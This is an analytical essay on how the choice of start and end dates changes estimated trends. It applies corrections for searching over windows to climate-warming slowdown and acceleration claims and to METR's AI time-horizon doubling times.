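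This is a good objection to the comparison by Lewandowsky and colleagues that starts in 1951, but it isn't enough to support the claim of a slowdown. Rahmstorf and colleagues started their baseline in 1972, and Risbey and colleagues started theirs in 1970 or 1974, depending on the data set. Neither group found a significant change. Risbey and colleagues add that they could not tell whether the significance test used by Fyfe and colleagues had allowed for the choice of period or for the jump between lines.

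The preferred baseline, 1972 to 2001, is also a problem because, according to Fyfe and colleagues, the Pacific was then in its warm phase and natural influences added to the warming. Comparing it with a period when natural influences slowed the warming exaggerates any change in the human-caused trend.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "slowdown" means. Both sides accept that measured temperatures rose more slowly for some years. Rahmstorf and colleagues wanted to know whether the underlying trend had changed, and a swing in the Pacific is noise for that purpose, even if scientists can explain it. The distinction matters for forecasts because temperatures should catch up with the underlying trend when the swing reverses. Fyfe and colleagues expected such a surge if natural variability had caused the slowdown.

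### The same dispute about acceleration

After record heat in 2023, people began to claim that warming had sped up rather than slowed. In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) searched four data sets running to 2023 for changes in slope and found none after the 1970s.

In the HadCRUT calculation, searching for the date of a change raised the threshold for detecting one. The largest difference between joined lines came from a split after 2012, where the rate rose by 53%, from 0.19 to 0.29 °C per decade. If that date had been fixed beforehand, the difference would have needed to exceed 2.01 standard errors. Because the date came from a search, the threshold was 3.11, based on simulations of 100,000 series with no change. The actual difference was 1.53 standard errors, so the acceleration was not significant by either threshold. To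 pass the higher one, the recent rate would have had to be more than double the earlier rate.

Beaulieu and colleagues also showed that a less careful analysis could have found a surge. When they used separate lines and ignored the correlation between successive years, the fit included an acceleration in 2012. They rejected one-sided tests because testing only for faster warming when the data already seem to show it is another way of choosing the analysis after seeing the data. They claimed only that the record was too short to tell whether the pace of warming had changed, and noted that accounting for El Niño would make a change detectable sooner.

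In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026), Foster and Rahmstorf, two critics of the slowdown claims, used independent records of El Niño, volcanic dust and solar activity to estimate the effect of each on temperature, then subtracted those effects. In all five adjusted data sets, which ran to 2024, they found a change of slope in 2013 or 2014, with over 99% confidence after allowing for the search over dates. When they fitted a smooth curve instead of two lines, the confidence was over 98%.

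Without adjusting for known sources of noise, Foster and Rahmstorf could not reach 95% confidence, even with the additional year of data, 2024. Removing such noise can reveal a change that would otherwise take many more years to detect. The hot years 2023 and 2024 did help once the noise was lower, since only two of the five adjusted data sets reached 95% confidence without them.

An adjustment gives the analyst new choices, so it could itself be a product of searching. This is less of a concern here because Foster and Rahmstorf published an earlier version of their method in 2011. Lenssen (2026) points out in *How robust is our accelerometer?* that it gave no evidence of acceleration then. Lenssen, a climate scientist, considers the newer methods generally sound but objects that the tests leave out the uncertainty in the adjustment. Foster and Rahmstorf also acknowledge that they may not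 have removed all of El Niño's effect on 2023 and 2024. The reported confidence is therefore probably somewhat too high.

*Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) deals with another kind of search, in which researchers test for acceleration again whenever new data arrive. Each new test is another chance of a false alarm. Vera-Valdés fitted curves to 432 windows, all starting in 1970 and one ending in each month from 1990 to 2025, and corrected for the repeated testing. After accounting for El Niño and solar activity, acceleration became detectable in 2023 or 2024 in three data sets and not at all in the other two. Without the correction, those three would have appeared to show it six to seven and a half years earlier.

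The table lists the number of data sets in which acceleration passed at the 95% level, after each paper's allowance for searching.

| Analysis | Data to | Natural influences removed | Data sets that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaulieu and colleagues | 2023 | no | 0 of 4 |
| Foster and Rahmstorf | 2024 | no | 0 of 5 |
| Foster and Rahmstorf | 2022 | yes | 2 of 5 |
| Foster and Rahmstorf | 2024 | yes | 5 of 5 |
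| Vera-Valdés | 2025 | no | 0 of 5 |
| Vera-Valdés | 2025 | yes | 3 of 5 |

No analysis in the table detects acceleration without removing natural influences. A single test by Vera-Valdés on the full adjusted record, with no correction for earlier looks at the data, detects acceleration in all five data sets. The stricter count of three data sets is the better guide here because people had already been testing the claim for years.

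The acceleration now has much better support than the slowdown ever had. Fyfe and colleagues attributed the slowdown mainly to natural influences, whereas removing such influences makes the acceleration clearer. The date and size of the acceleration are less certain. Vera-Valdés proves that a test for a sudden change of slope will also find one in a smoothly accelerating series, so warming may not have sped up abruptly in 2013 or 2014. Foster and Rahmstorf estimate the current rate of warming at 0.25 to 0.29 °C per decade by fitting a curve and 0.34 to 0.42 by fitting joined lines. Bennedsen and Vera-Valdés (2026), in *The kinematics of global warming*, estimate 0.47 with a more flexible model. They also find significant average acceleration since 2015 in all five data sets, but earlier work on much the same data had already pointed to about that year, so this is not an independent test.

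Climate scientists could subtract El Niño's effect from global temperature because they measure El Niño separately. AI benchmarks have no comparable record of which models scored well by luck, so researchers can rarely make a similar adjustment to an AI trend.

### Signs of a selected window

A reader can often tell that someone chose a window for its slope. The signs below are reasons to ask for a test that accounts for the search for a window. They don't prove a claim false, since early claims of faster warming showed some of them too.

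- The window starts or ends at an extreme value, as a pause starting in the hot year of 1998 does.
- The author gives no reason for the dates, or the only reason is that the curve seems to bend there. A better reason comes from outside the series, like the growth in human influence that Fyfe and colleagues used to justify 1972.
- Moving the start by a year or two removes the result, or the author does not show neighbouring windows. Different authors may also date the same event differently.
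- The author uses one data set when several exist, and it happens to be the one with the most extreme trend.
- Two trend lines have a gap between them that the text never mentions.
- The same definition, applied to earlier years, finds the same event again and again.
- The name stays the same while its meaning weakens, as when "pause" came to mean slower warming.
- The p-value is for a single window. For a rough correction, count the windows of that length in the record, call the number m, and calculate 1 − (1 − p)^m. This usually overstates the chance of a false alarm, because windows overlap, so a result that still looks unlikely deserves attention. With 30 windows, a p-value of 0.02 becomes 0.45, while a p-value of 0.0001 becomes only 0.003.

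## The doubling time of AI time horizons under different start dates

METR gives the doubling time of AI time horizons for three start dates, so readers can see how much the start date changes the estimate without refitting the trend. In January 2026, METR replaced its original task suite, 1.0, with a larger one, 1.1, and published results for both. Every window in the table ends with models from late 2025. Growth per year is 2^(365/d), where d is the doubling time in days.

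| Start | Suite | Doubling time | METR's interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.0 | 196 days | 162 to 223 | 3.6-fold (3.1 to 4.8) |
| 2019 | 1.1, with 1.0 before 2023 | 196 days | not given | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 1.0 | 165 days | 129 to 211 | 4.6-fold (3.3 to 7.1) |
| 2023 | 1.1 | 131 days | 107 to 161 | 6.9-fold (4.8 to 10.6) |
| 2024 | 1.0 | 109 days | not given | 10-fold |
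| 2024 | 1.1 | 89 days | not given | 17-fold |

The start date affects the slope more than the choice of suite does. On suite 1.1, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 makes the slope 2.2 times as steep. Changing the suite makes it at most 1.26 times as steep, and this largest change occurs in the window starting in 2023. METR describes that change as progress being 20% faster, but the doubling time fell by 20%, and the number of doublings per year rose by 26%.

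The gap becomes very large in a forecast. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes on suite 1.1. After two years, doubling every 196 days would raise that to about 70 hours, which is less than half of a 167-hour working month. Doubling every 89 days would raise it to about 1,600 hours, or nearly ten working months. The horizon would reach one month in July 2028 at the slower rate and in February 2027 at the faster one. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

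### How the new suite steepened the line

METR expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also corrected the description, the estimated human time or both for 53 existing tasks. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. At the same time, METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

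METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models measured on the old suite. Some models were no longer available, and others had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. Re-estimating the oldest three, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, would have required major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. For the window from 2019, METR therefore kept the old horizons of those three and combined them with the new horizons of later models.

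The doubling time from 2019 stayed at 196 days partly because the values of the three oldest models did not change. Those models are isolated at the early end of the window, so they have large weights in the slope. GPT-4, from 2023, is much closer to the average date and has little weight.

In a window that starts in 2023, GPT-4 is the first point, so its value strongly affects the trend estimate. The time horizon of the March 2023 version fell from 5.4 minutes on the old suite to 3.5 on the new one, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The two models came out 877 days apart. Over that period the horizon doubled 4.7 times on the old suite and 5.9 times on the new one, so the doubling time calculated from these two points alone drops from 188 days to 148. GPT-4's lower score and GPT-5's higher score contribute almost equally to the drop.

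The window from 2024 excludes both versions of GPT-4, so the change from 109 days to 89 must come from later models. One is GPT-4o, from May 2024, whose horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to about 5. METR attributes most of the changes across models to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small share to the new software. The division is less clear for GPT-4o, because switching software lowered its horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 on the old tasks but only from 6 to 5 on the new ones.

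### What METR's intervals cover

METR notes that the new estimate of the doubling time from 2023, 131 days, lies within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. The old estimate of 165 days is just outside the new interval of 107 to 161 days. Neither comparison properly tests whether the two suites give different doubling times.

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing tasks and runs at random from the existing data, with repeats, and refitting the trend many times. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of similar tasks. But the two suites have 155 tasks in common. If those tasks happen to favour recent models, they affect both estimates, so chance alone should produce a smaller difference than the intervals suggest. A direct test would use the same models and the same random draw of the shared tasks for both suites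 in each round, then record the difference between the two slopes. METR reports no such test, but it thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and therefore a slightly different trend.

The bootstrap also keeps the start date and the list of models fixed, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from choosing 2023 instead of 2024.

### Moving the start one model at a time

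METR's January figures include suite 1.1 horizons for seven models that were at the frontier when they came out: the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 (3.5 and 3.6 minutes), GPT-4o (5), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60), o3 (121), GPT-5 (214) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320). A least-squares line through these seven gives doubling times of 131 days from 2023 and 90 days from 2024, almost the same as METR's own fit to 11 models, so the seven are enough to try more start dates. The last column extends each line to late November 2026, a year after the last model.

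| First model in window | Number of models | Doubling time | Horizon predicted for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 7 | 131 days | 33 hours |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 6 | 104 days | 74 hours |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5 | 90 days | 124 hours |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 4 | 120 days | 49 hours |
| o3, April 2025 | 3 | 158 days | 27 hours |

The doubling time falls as the start date moves later, then rises again. The largest step in the series is from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the time horizon rose twelvefold in nine months. OpenAI released its first reasoning models during that period. A window that starts with GPT-4o begins with this jump, which makes the fitted line steeper. Starting one model later excludes the jump. So METR's shortest doubling time, 89 days, probably reflects in part a single gain that may not recur.

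The slower figures from 2025 are not evidence of a slowdown. With only four models, the 95% interval around the 120-day estimate runs from 66 days to nearly two years, even assuming independent noise.

A single new model can also move these short windows a long way. Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the interval of 5 to 66 hours, came out in February 2026 with a central estimate of 12 hours, Lee reported, twice that of GPT-5.2 two months earlier. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. Adding the model to the series gives these doubling times:

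| Start | If the horizon is 5 hours | 12 hours | 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 134 days | 125 days | 111 days |
| February 2025 | 154 days | 109 days | 70 days |

The new point is not strictly comparable with the other seven because METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026. This doesn't affect the main result, that the uncertainty in one model's score more than doubles the estimated pace in the short window but changes it by about a fifth in the long one.

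METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR also lacks the capacity to test every release, so the end of the window depends partly on which models it has had time to test. It lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a measured horizon.

### Errors in the tasks and choices of definition

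METR's checks suggest that most measurement problems don't change the long-run slope much. Kwa and colleagues ran three further experiments and found little evidence of a slower trend on somewhat more realistic tasks, though they couldn't rule one out for the full range of work that software engineers do. In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors reviewed its assumptions for METR and found that random errors in the human times hardly affected the results, and that it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Averaging the human times differently would raise them by about 25%, but raising them all by the same factor doesn't change the slope.

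The review expresses less confidence about recent acceleration. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in suite 1.1 and estimated the rest. According to the review, if those estimates are systematically too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The horizon doubled about 13 times from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and six times from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5. If the longest tasks made the latest horizon twice as long as it should be, the error would account for one of the roughly 13 doublings in the long window and one of the six in the short window.

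The review mentions that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, which is a doubling every three and a half months, and it defends a long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months. Both rates can be right because they cover different windows.

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% delays the forecast more when the trend is slower. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* finds a delay of a few months when extrapolating recent progress and about a year when extrapolating the long-run rate. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, it needs two more doublings to reach the same length, which takes about six months at 89 days per doubling and 13 months at 196.

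Changing the definition of the horizon can change the trend's slope even when the dates stay the same. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the task length at which a model stops being more reliable than the people METR timed. By that definition the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual 50% horizon over the same period. To see why, let x be the logarithm of task length, and let the log-odds of success be a − bx for the model and A − Bx for people. The horizon is where the two lines cross, at x = (a − A)/(b − B). If success falls off at nearly the same rate for both, b − B is close to zero, and a small improvement in the model moves the crossing point a long way.

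### Straight line or curve

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon, which assumes exponential growth. It found that an exponential curve fit models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, because it has seen no slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

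The doubling time is less clear with a later start. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to METR's horizons from 2023 onwards, including a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. It fitted them to the logarithm of the horizon, so even the quadratic means faster than exponential growth. To test the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the data up to January 2024, predicted the later horizons, then added one more observation and repeated this. It found that progress had sped up compared with the single straight line, but several of the accelerating curves predicted the data well, so it could not determine the current rate of growth.

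Curves that fit the past similarly can make very different predictions. On the seven models above, a quadratic has less than half the squared error of a straight line, so an analyst might well prefer it. The straight line from March 2023 predicts a horizon of 33 hours in November 2026, and the quadratic predicts 630 hours. The METR review makes the same point about the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Changing one parameter, which sets how quickly successive doublings get easier, can move the model's predicted date for an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

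### The sceptics' windows

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, many people took it as a sign of sudden acceleration. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the model was close to trend on the ECI. He was right to resist the conclusion, since one endpoint in a range that METR calls unreliable can't establish a change of pace. But the ECI is a different measure, so a normal result there doesn't show what happened to time horizons. The 80% horizon isn't an independent check either. METR fits a two-parameter curve to each model's success rates, and the METR review points out that better results on very hard tasks can flatten that curve and lower the 80% horizon.

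In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Ramez Naam uses records of AI agents' performance on actual research work inside companies to estimate their 80% horizons, the task lengths at which they succeed 80% of the time. His estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons predicted from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies.

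The claim that there is a gap in levels is stronger, because it doesn't depend on a choice of window. METR's method would produce some of that gap, because the people METR times are new to each task, and someone who already knows the project would often be much faster.

The claim about growth is based on four months of data. In that time, a horizon that doubles every 89 days grows 2.6-fold, and one that doubles every 196 days grows 1.5-fold. A moderate error in the first or last measurement could make one look like the other. The window could also start in March instead of June, since OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares March with October. Over those seven months, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

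A rough calculation converts these rates into horizons. In METR's logistic model, the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. One group's tasks are twice as long as the other's, so the two success rates for each month determine that month's line.

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's rates | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
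| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, which is within METR's range. The 80% horizon hardly changes, because success rose more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are uncertain because they are extrapolated from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, but they suggest that Naam's slow growth may come from the 80% threshold as much as from the June start. An 80% threshold is reasonable for deciding what to delegate, but a slow trend at 80% is compatible with a fast one at 50%.

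The mix of work could also affect the trend. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models. If researchers start giving agents harder kinds of work, the average success rate can stall even as the agents improve.

### The latest estimate

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's newest estimate on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or tenfold per year. The new suite also includes open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on these. Newsroom America reported that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none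 of the results useful.

The headline doubling time in METR's original paper was seven months, but both news reports say the original chart showed a doubling every four months, which makes the new figure of 3.6 months look like a slight acceleration. Four months is closer to the January estimate for the window from 2023, which was 131 days, or 4.3 months. The new figure, about 110 days, is faster than that estimate but slower than the 89 days for the window from 2024. Neither report gives the start date behind the 3.6 months, and the tasks have changed again, so readers can't tell from the new figure whether the trend has sped up since January.

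GPT-6 Astra offers a check on the earlier forecasts. If a working week is 40 hours, the closest predictions are 33 hours, from the line starting in March 2023, and 49 hours, from the line starting in February 2025. The line starting with GPT-4o predicted 124 hours, about three times too many, and the quadratic's prediction was too high by a factor of 16. These predictions are for late November. The model came out earlier, so the predictions for its release date are somewhat lower, but the quadratic's is still far too high.

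Growth may still slow. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January release, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) used a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. The November estimate is still tenfold a year.

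## Statistical methods for a window that was not fixed in advance

METR's doubling time ranges from 89 to 196 days on the same test suite, depending on the start date, and nobody had committed to a start date before the scores existed. An analyst in that position can still report an honest result by adjusting significance tests for the search over windows, comparing windows by how well they forecast, or showing every reasonable window. If data are still arriving, the analyst also has to limit false alarms from repeated testing. Each of these methods has a drawback, usually a lower chance of detecting a real change.

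### Simulating the whole search

In the invented series of eight scores, the steepest three-year slope is 14.5 points a year, in years 3 to 5. Suppose the analyst knows that the long-run rate is 10 and that the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points. A three-year slope then has a standard error of 2.1, so 14.5 is 2.1 standard errors too high. For a window fixed in advance, the two-sided p-value would be 0.034. But the series contains six three-year windows, and the analyst picked the most extreme. A simulation can correct for this:

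1. Generate eight artificial scores that rise by exactly 10 points a year, and add random noise with a standard deviation of 3.
2. Calculate the slope in each of the six three-year windows.
3. Record only the slope furthest from 10, in either direction.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and count how often the recorded slope is at least 4.5 points from 10.

That happens in about 17% of series, so the corrected p-value is 0.17. The Bonferroni correction multiplies 0.034 by six and gives 0.20. In a window fixed in advance, a slope has to differ from 10 by 4.2 points to be significant at the 5% level. If the window was not fixed in advance, the required difference is 5.5 points according to the simulation and 5.6 according to Bonferroni.

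The two corrections nearly agree because the six slopes depend on mostly different scores. A three-point slope depends only on the first and last scores, so the slopes for years 1 to 3 and years 2 to 4 have no scores in common. Overlap matters much more with longer windows, as in the climate simulations, where Bonferroni gave 57% and simulation gave 31%.

The simulation has to copy everything the analyst did. If the analyst estimated the baseline slope from the data, the program must re-estimate it in each artificial series. If the analyst tried windows of three, four and five years, kept only frontier models, or moved the breakpoint to whichever model release looked best, the program must do the same. An analyst who can't remember every window they tried should include all those that would have seemed natural.

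The main assumption is the noise model. If the real noise is correlated, simulating independent noise overstates how unusual a slope is. The method works for any search that the analyst can program.

### Tests for a breakpoint at an unknown date

A common case is a trend that seems to bend at a date for which there is no outside reason. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, worked out the theory for this case. The *supremum test* calculates a statistic for a break at every permitted date and keeps the largest. It then compares that value with the distribution of the largest statistic in series without a break, rather than with the usual threshold for a single date.

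The analyst has to exclude break dates near both ends of the series, because a break there would leave too few observations on one side to estimate anything. The manual for Stata's *estat sbsingle* command says that Andrews recommends leaving out 15% at each end when there is no better guide. With ten models, 15% is one and a half, so a trend needs a stricter rule, such as at least three models on each side.

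Published tables of thresholds are risky in small samples. O'Reilly and Whelan, in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that these thresholds give too many false breaks when the explanatory variables are highly persistent or the size of the noise varies, and proposed simulating the thresholds instead. The tables also contained a mistake for ten years. Andrews (2003), in a corrigendum with the same title as the original paper, reported that one set of values, for tests of eight coefficients, gave 8.4% false alarms instead of 5%. The tables also assume explanatory variables without a trend, whereas the explanatory variable in a trend regression is time.

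The test can fit two separate lines or two lines that meet. Making the lines meet prevents a jump from being mistaken for a change of slope. In the invented series, the strongest bend for joined lines is in year 5, where the slope changes by 1.1 standard errors. With eight points and a search over dates, the change would need to be about 3.6 standard errors to be significant, so the test correctly detects no change of slope.

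If there may be several breaks, the usual method is Bai and Perron's. For each possible number of breaks, it finds the dates that give the smallest total squared error. A test or a penalty for complexity then determines how many breaks to keep. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) uses this method with the Schwarz criterion, which picks the model with the lowest value of n ln(R/n) + k ln n, where n is the number of observations, R is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of estimated quantities.

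Using a criterion to select breaks is unsafe with very few points. In the invented series, one line (two coefficients) has a criterion of 24.6, while two separate lines that split after year 5 (four coefficients and a break date) have a criterion of 21.9. The criterion therefore selects a break, even though the signal never changed. Pesaran and Timmermann required at least ten observations between breaks, and a series of 15 models is too short to divide into two such segments.

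### How often these tests miss a real change

The table shows the chance of detecting a large change, a sudden fall in the doubling time from 5 months to 2.5. A new model appears every three months, and the noise has a standard deviation of half a doubling. The fitted lines meet at the break, and the search leaves at least three models on each side, counting the model at the break. The thresholds are in standard errors and come from an approximate formula for the largest statistic from many overlapping tests. They allow for estimating the noise from the same data. A change counts as detected if the statistic at the true date passes the threshold.

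| Models | Threshold if date known | Threshold if date searched | Break mid-series, date known | Break mid-series, date searched | Break at third-latest model, date known | Break at third-latest model, date searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 35% | 17% | 25% | 11% |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 65% | 37% | 34% | 15% |
| 12 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 89% | 67% | 40% | 18% |
| 15 | 2.2 | 3.0 | over 99% | 96% | 48% | 23% |

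With 15 models, a search will usually find a doubling of pace if it happened halfway through. But people mostly argue about whether progress has sped up recently, and a search misses a doubling at the third-latest model more than three times in four. Adding older models hardly helps, because too few models come after the change.

Smaller changes are much harder to find. If the pace rises by half instead of doubling, a search detects a mid-series break 36% of the time with 15 models and 5% of the time with eight, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. Finding no significant acceleration in a series of ten models is therefore very weak evidence of a steady trend.

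A break is harder to detect when its date is unknown, and more data do not remove this disadvantage. In *Testing for Structural Breaks at Unknown Time*, El-Shagi and Giesen (2010) simulated series of 100 observations with breaks just large enough to reach significance if the analyst knew the date. A test at the known date would detect such breaks about half the time, but the best tests for an unknown date detected them less than 40% of the time. Those tests averaged the evidence over all dates instead of keeping the largest value, which gives somewhat more power in small samples but doesn't indicate when the break happened. All the tests did badly when the noise had occasional extreme values, which is a concern for benchmark scores.

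### Forecast tests that allow for the split

Another way to judge a trend model is to test its forecasts on later data that were not used to fit it. The analyst fits two models, such as a straight line and a line that bends, to the early data, forecasts the next value with each, then adds the observed value to the data and repeats. This looks safer than testing the fit on all the data, but the analyst still has to choose where the forecasts begin.

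Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, compared a simple model with one that had a single useless extra coefficient. If a researcher tried every starting point between 10% and 90% of the way through the sample and kept the best result, a 5% test favoured the useless coefficient 15% of the time, rising to nearly 22% with five extra coefficients. After such a search, the smallest p-value has to be below 1.3% for the result to be significant at 5%.

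Most of these false positives came from late starting points, which leave few forecasts to evaluate. Real improvements were easiest to detect with an early start. Holding back only the last few observations therefore raises the risk of a false positive and makes a real improvement harder to detect.

Hansen and Timmermann applied the correction to monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010. The gap between the yields of riskier and safer company bonds seemed to predict returns only if the evaluation started between the early 1950s and the early 1970s. Its smallest p-value was 0.034, which rose above 0.10 after correction. For the dividend yield, the smallest p-value was below 0.001, so the result remained significant after correction.

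*Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) deals with the length of the estimation window. In its simulations with 200 observations, trying every length from 30 to 170 and reporting the best result gave false positives 17.5% to 25.3% of the time. Trying only five lengths still gave false positives more than 13% of the time.

Their remedy is to calculate the test statistic for every window length except the shortest and longest 15%, then use either the largest value or the average. For a two-sided comparison of two models, neither of which is a special case of the other, the usual threshold is 1.96. Under this method, the threshold is 2.75 for the largest absolute value and 1.74 for the average absolute value. The average has a lower threshold because a single lucky window has little effect on it.

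Allowing for the search can also strengthen a finding. Earlier researchers had used a 120-month window to test whether economic models predict exchange rates better than a forecast of no change. Rossi and Inoue found more evidence of predictability when they considered every length, mostly in the shorter windows, perhaps because the relationships kept changing. A researcher who tries only one window can miss a real effect if that window is unsuitable.

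The econometrician Diebold objects to tests that count only the later forecasts, because they have less power than tests that use the entire sample and, in the settings that Hansen and Timmermann study, no compensating advantage. This objection is serious for AI trends because there are so few models. It doesn't apply to forecasts published before the models came out, because nobody could have adjusted those to fit the results.

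Both corrections also rely on long samples. The smallest sample in Rossi and Inoue's simulations had 50 observations, about four times the number of frontier models in METR's original trend. With a dozen models, the analyst would have to simulate the thresholds.

### Choosing or averaging windows for a forecast

An analyst who needs a good forecast, not proof that the trend changed, can worry less about finding the right window. Pesaran and Timmermann show that the best window often includes data from before a break, even when the analyst knows when the break happened.

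A simple case shows why. Suppose the analyst measures growth each quarter, with independent noise of standard deviation σ, and the underlying rate changed by Δ at a known date. The analyst averages v₁ quarters from before the change and v₂ from after it. The expected squared error in the current rate is

(v₁ / (v₁ + v₂))² Δ² + σ² / (v₁ + v₂).

The first term is the bias from using old data, and the second is the effect of noise. Suppose σ is 0.6 doublings per quarter and four quarters have passed since the change. Using only those four quarters gives a typical error of 0.30. Adding the four quarters before the change reduces it to 0.26 if the rate changed by 0.3, but raises it to 0.37 if the rate changed by 0.6. Old data are most useful when the change was small, few observations have followed it, and the noise was lower before it.

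In practice the analyst knows neither the date nor the size of the change. Pesaran and Timmermann compared several ways to proceed, using simulated series of 100 and 200 observations:

- **Data after the estimated break only.** This worked well for large breaks, which are easier to date. When a break came three quarters of the way through a series of 100, though, the estimated date was on average 13 observations too early.
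- **Cross-validation.** The analyst tries many start dates and keeps the one that best predicted the last quarter of the data. This was fairly reliable, but it needs enough data to spare a quarter for testing.
- **Averaging.** The analyst makes a forecast from every start date that leaves a minimum amount of data, then averages them. This did particularly well for small breaks. When there was no break, it was only 2% or 3% worse than using all the data.

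Directly calculating the best trade-off between bias and noise usually did slightly worse than using only the data after the break, because the calculation needs the date and size of the break, and the estimates of both are poor.

Researchers are still working on window selection. Inoue, Jin and Rossi (2014) consider relationships that drift rather than break suddenly (*Rolling window selection for out-of-sample forecasting with time-varying parameters*). Djogbenou (2026) considers models whose predictors the analyst must first extract from many other series, and chooses the window that minimizes the estimated forecast error (*Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*).

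For a dozen AI models, averaging across start dates is the most practical option. Averaging the November 2026 predictions from the five start dates tried earlier on METR's horizons, on the logarithmic scale, gives 53 hours. That is a third above the roughly 40 hours that GPT-6 Astra reached, while the prediction from the worst start date was three times too high. One outcome doesn't prove much, but averaging avoids relying on a single start date. It also gives recent models more weight, because they appear in every window.

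However, an averaged forecast can't show that progress has sped up, because it mixes windows from before and after any change and so has no breakpoint to test.

### Showing every reasonable window

The analyst can also publish the slope for every combination of start and end date. This grid uses the same seven METR horizons and gives the doubling time in days for each window that ends in 2025 and includes at least three models.

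| First model in window | Ends February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Ends April 2025 (o3) | Ends August 2025 (GPT-5) | Ends November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 176 | 144 | 133 | 131 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 113 | 101 | 100 | 104 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | | 76 | 81 | 90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | | | 95 | 120 |
| o3, April 2025 | | | | 158 |

Doubling times in the fastest and slowest windows differ by a factor of 2.3. The three fastest windows all start with GPT-4o, just before the largest jump in the series. In the top row, the doubling time falls each time the window gains a model, which looks like acceleration, but in the third row it rises. A reader who saw only one of those rows could easily misjudge whether progress was speeding up.

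A *specification curve* extends this to choices other than dates. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) describes a method in which the researcher lists the analyses that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant, plots all the results together, and tests them jointly. For a time horizon, the analyses might differ in the version of the task suite, the success threshold, and whether they count all models or only frontier models. The joint test can be a simulation like the one above. For example, the researcher can record the median slope ratio across all the analyses, then see how often artificial series with a steady trend give a median at least as high.

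Ecologists have automated the grid of windows to find out how often short studies mislead. *The broken window* (Bahlai, White and colleagues, 2021) fits a line to every run of at least three consecutive years in a long record and compares each slope with the slope of the whole record. In 12 years of firefly counts from Michigan, which had no overall trend (p = 0.70), 27 of the 55 possible windows had a statistically significant slope. Counts from 2005 to 2008 alone would have shown a steep decline (p = 0.000003).

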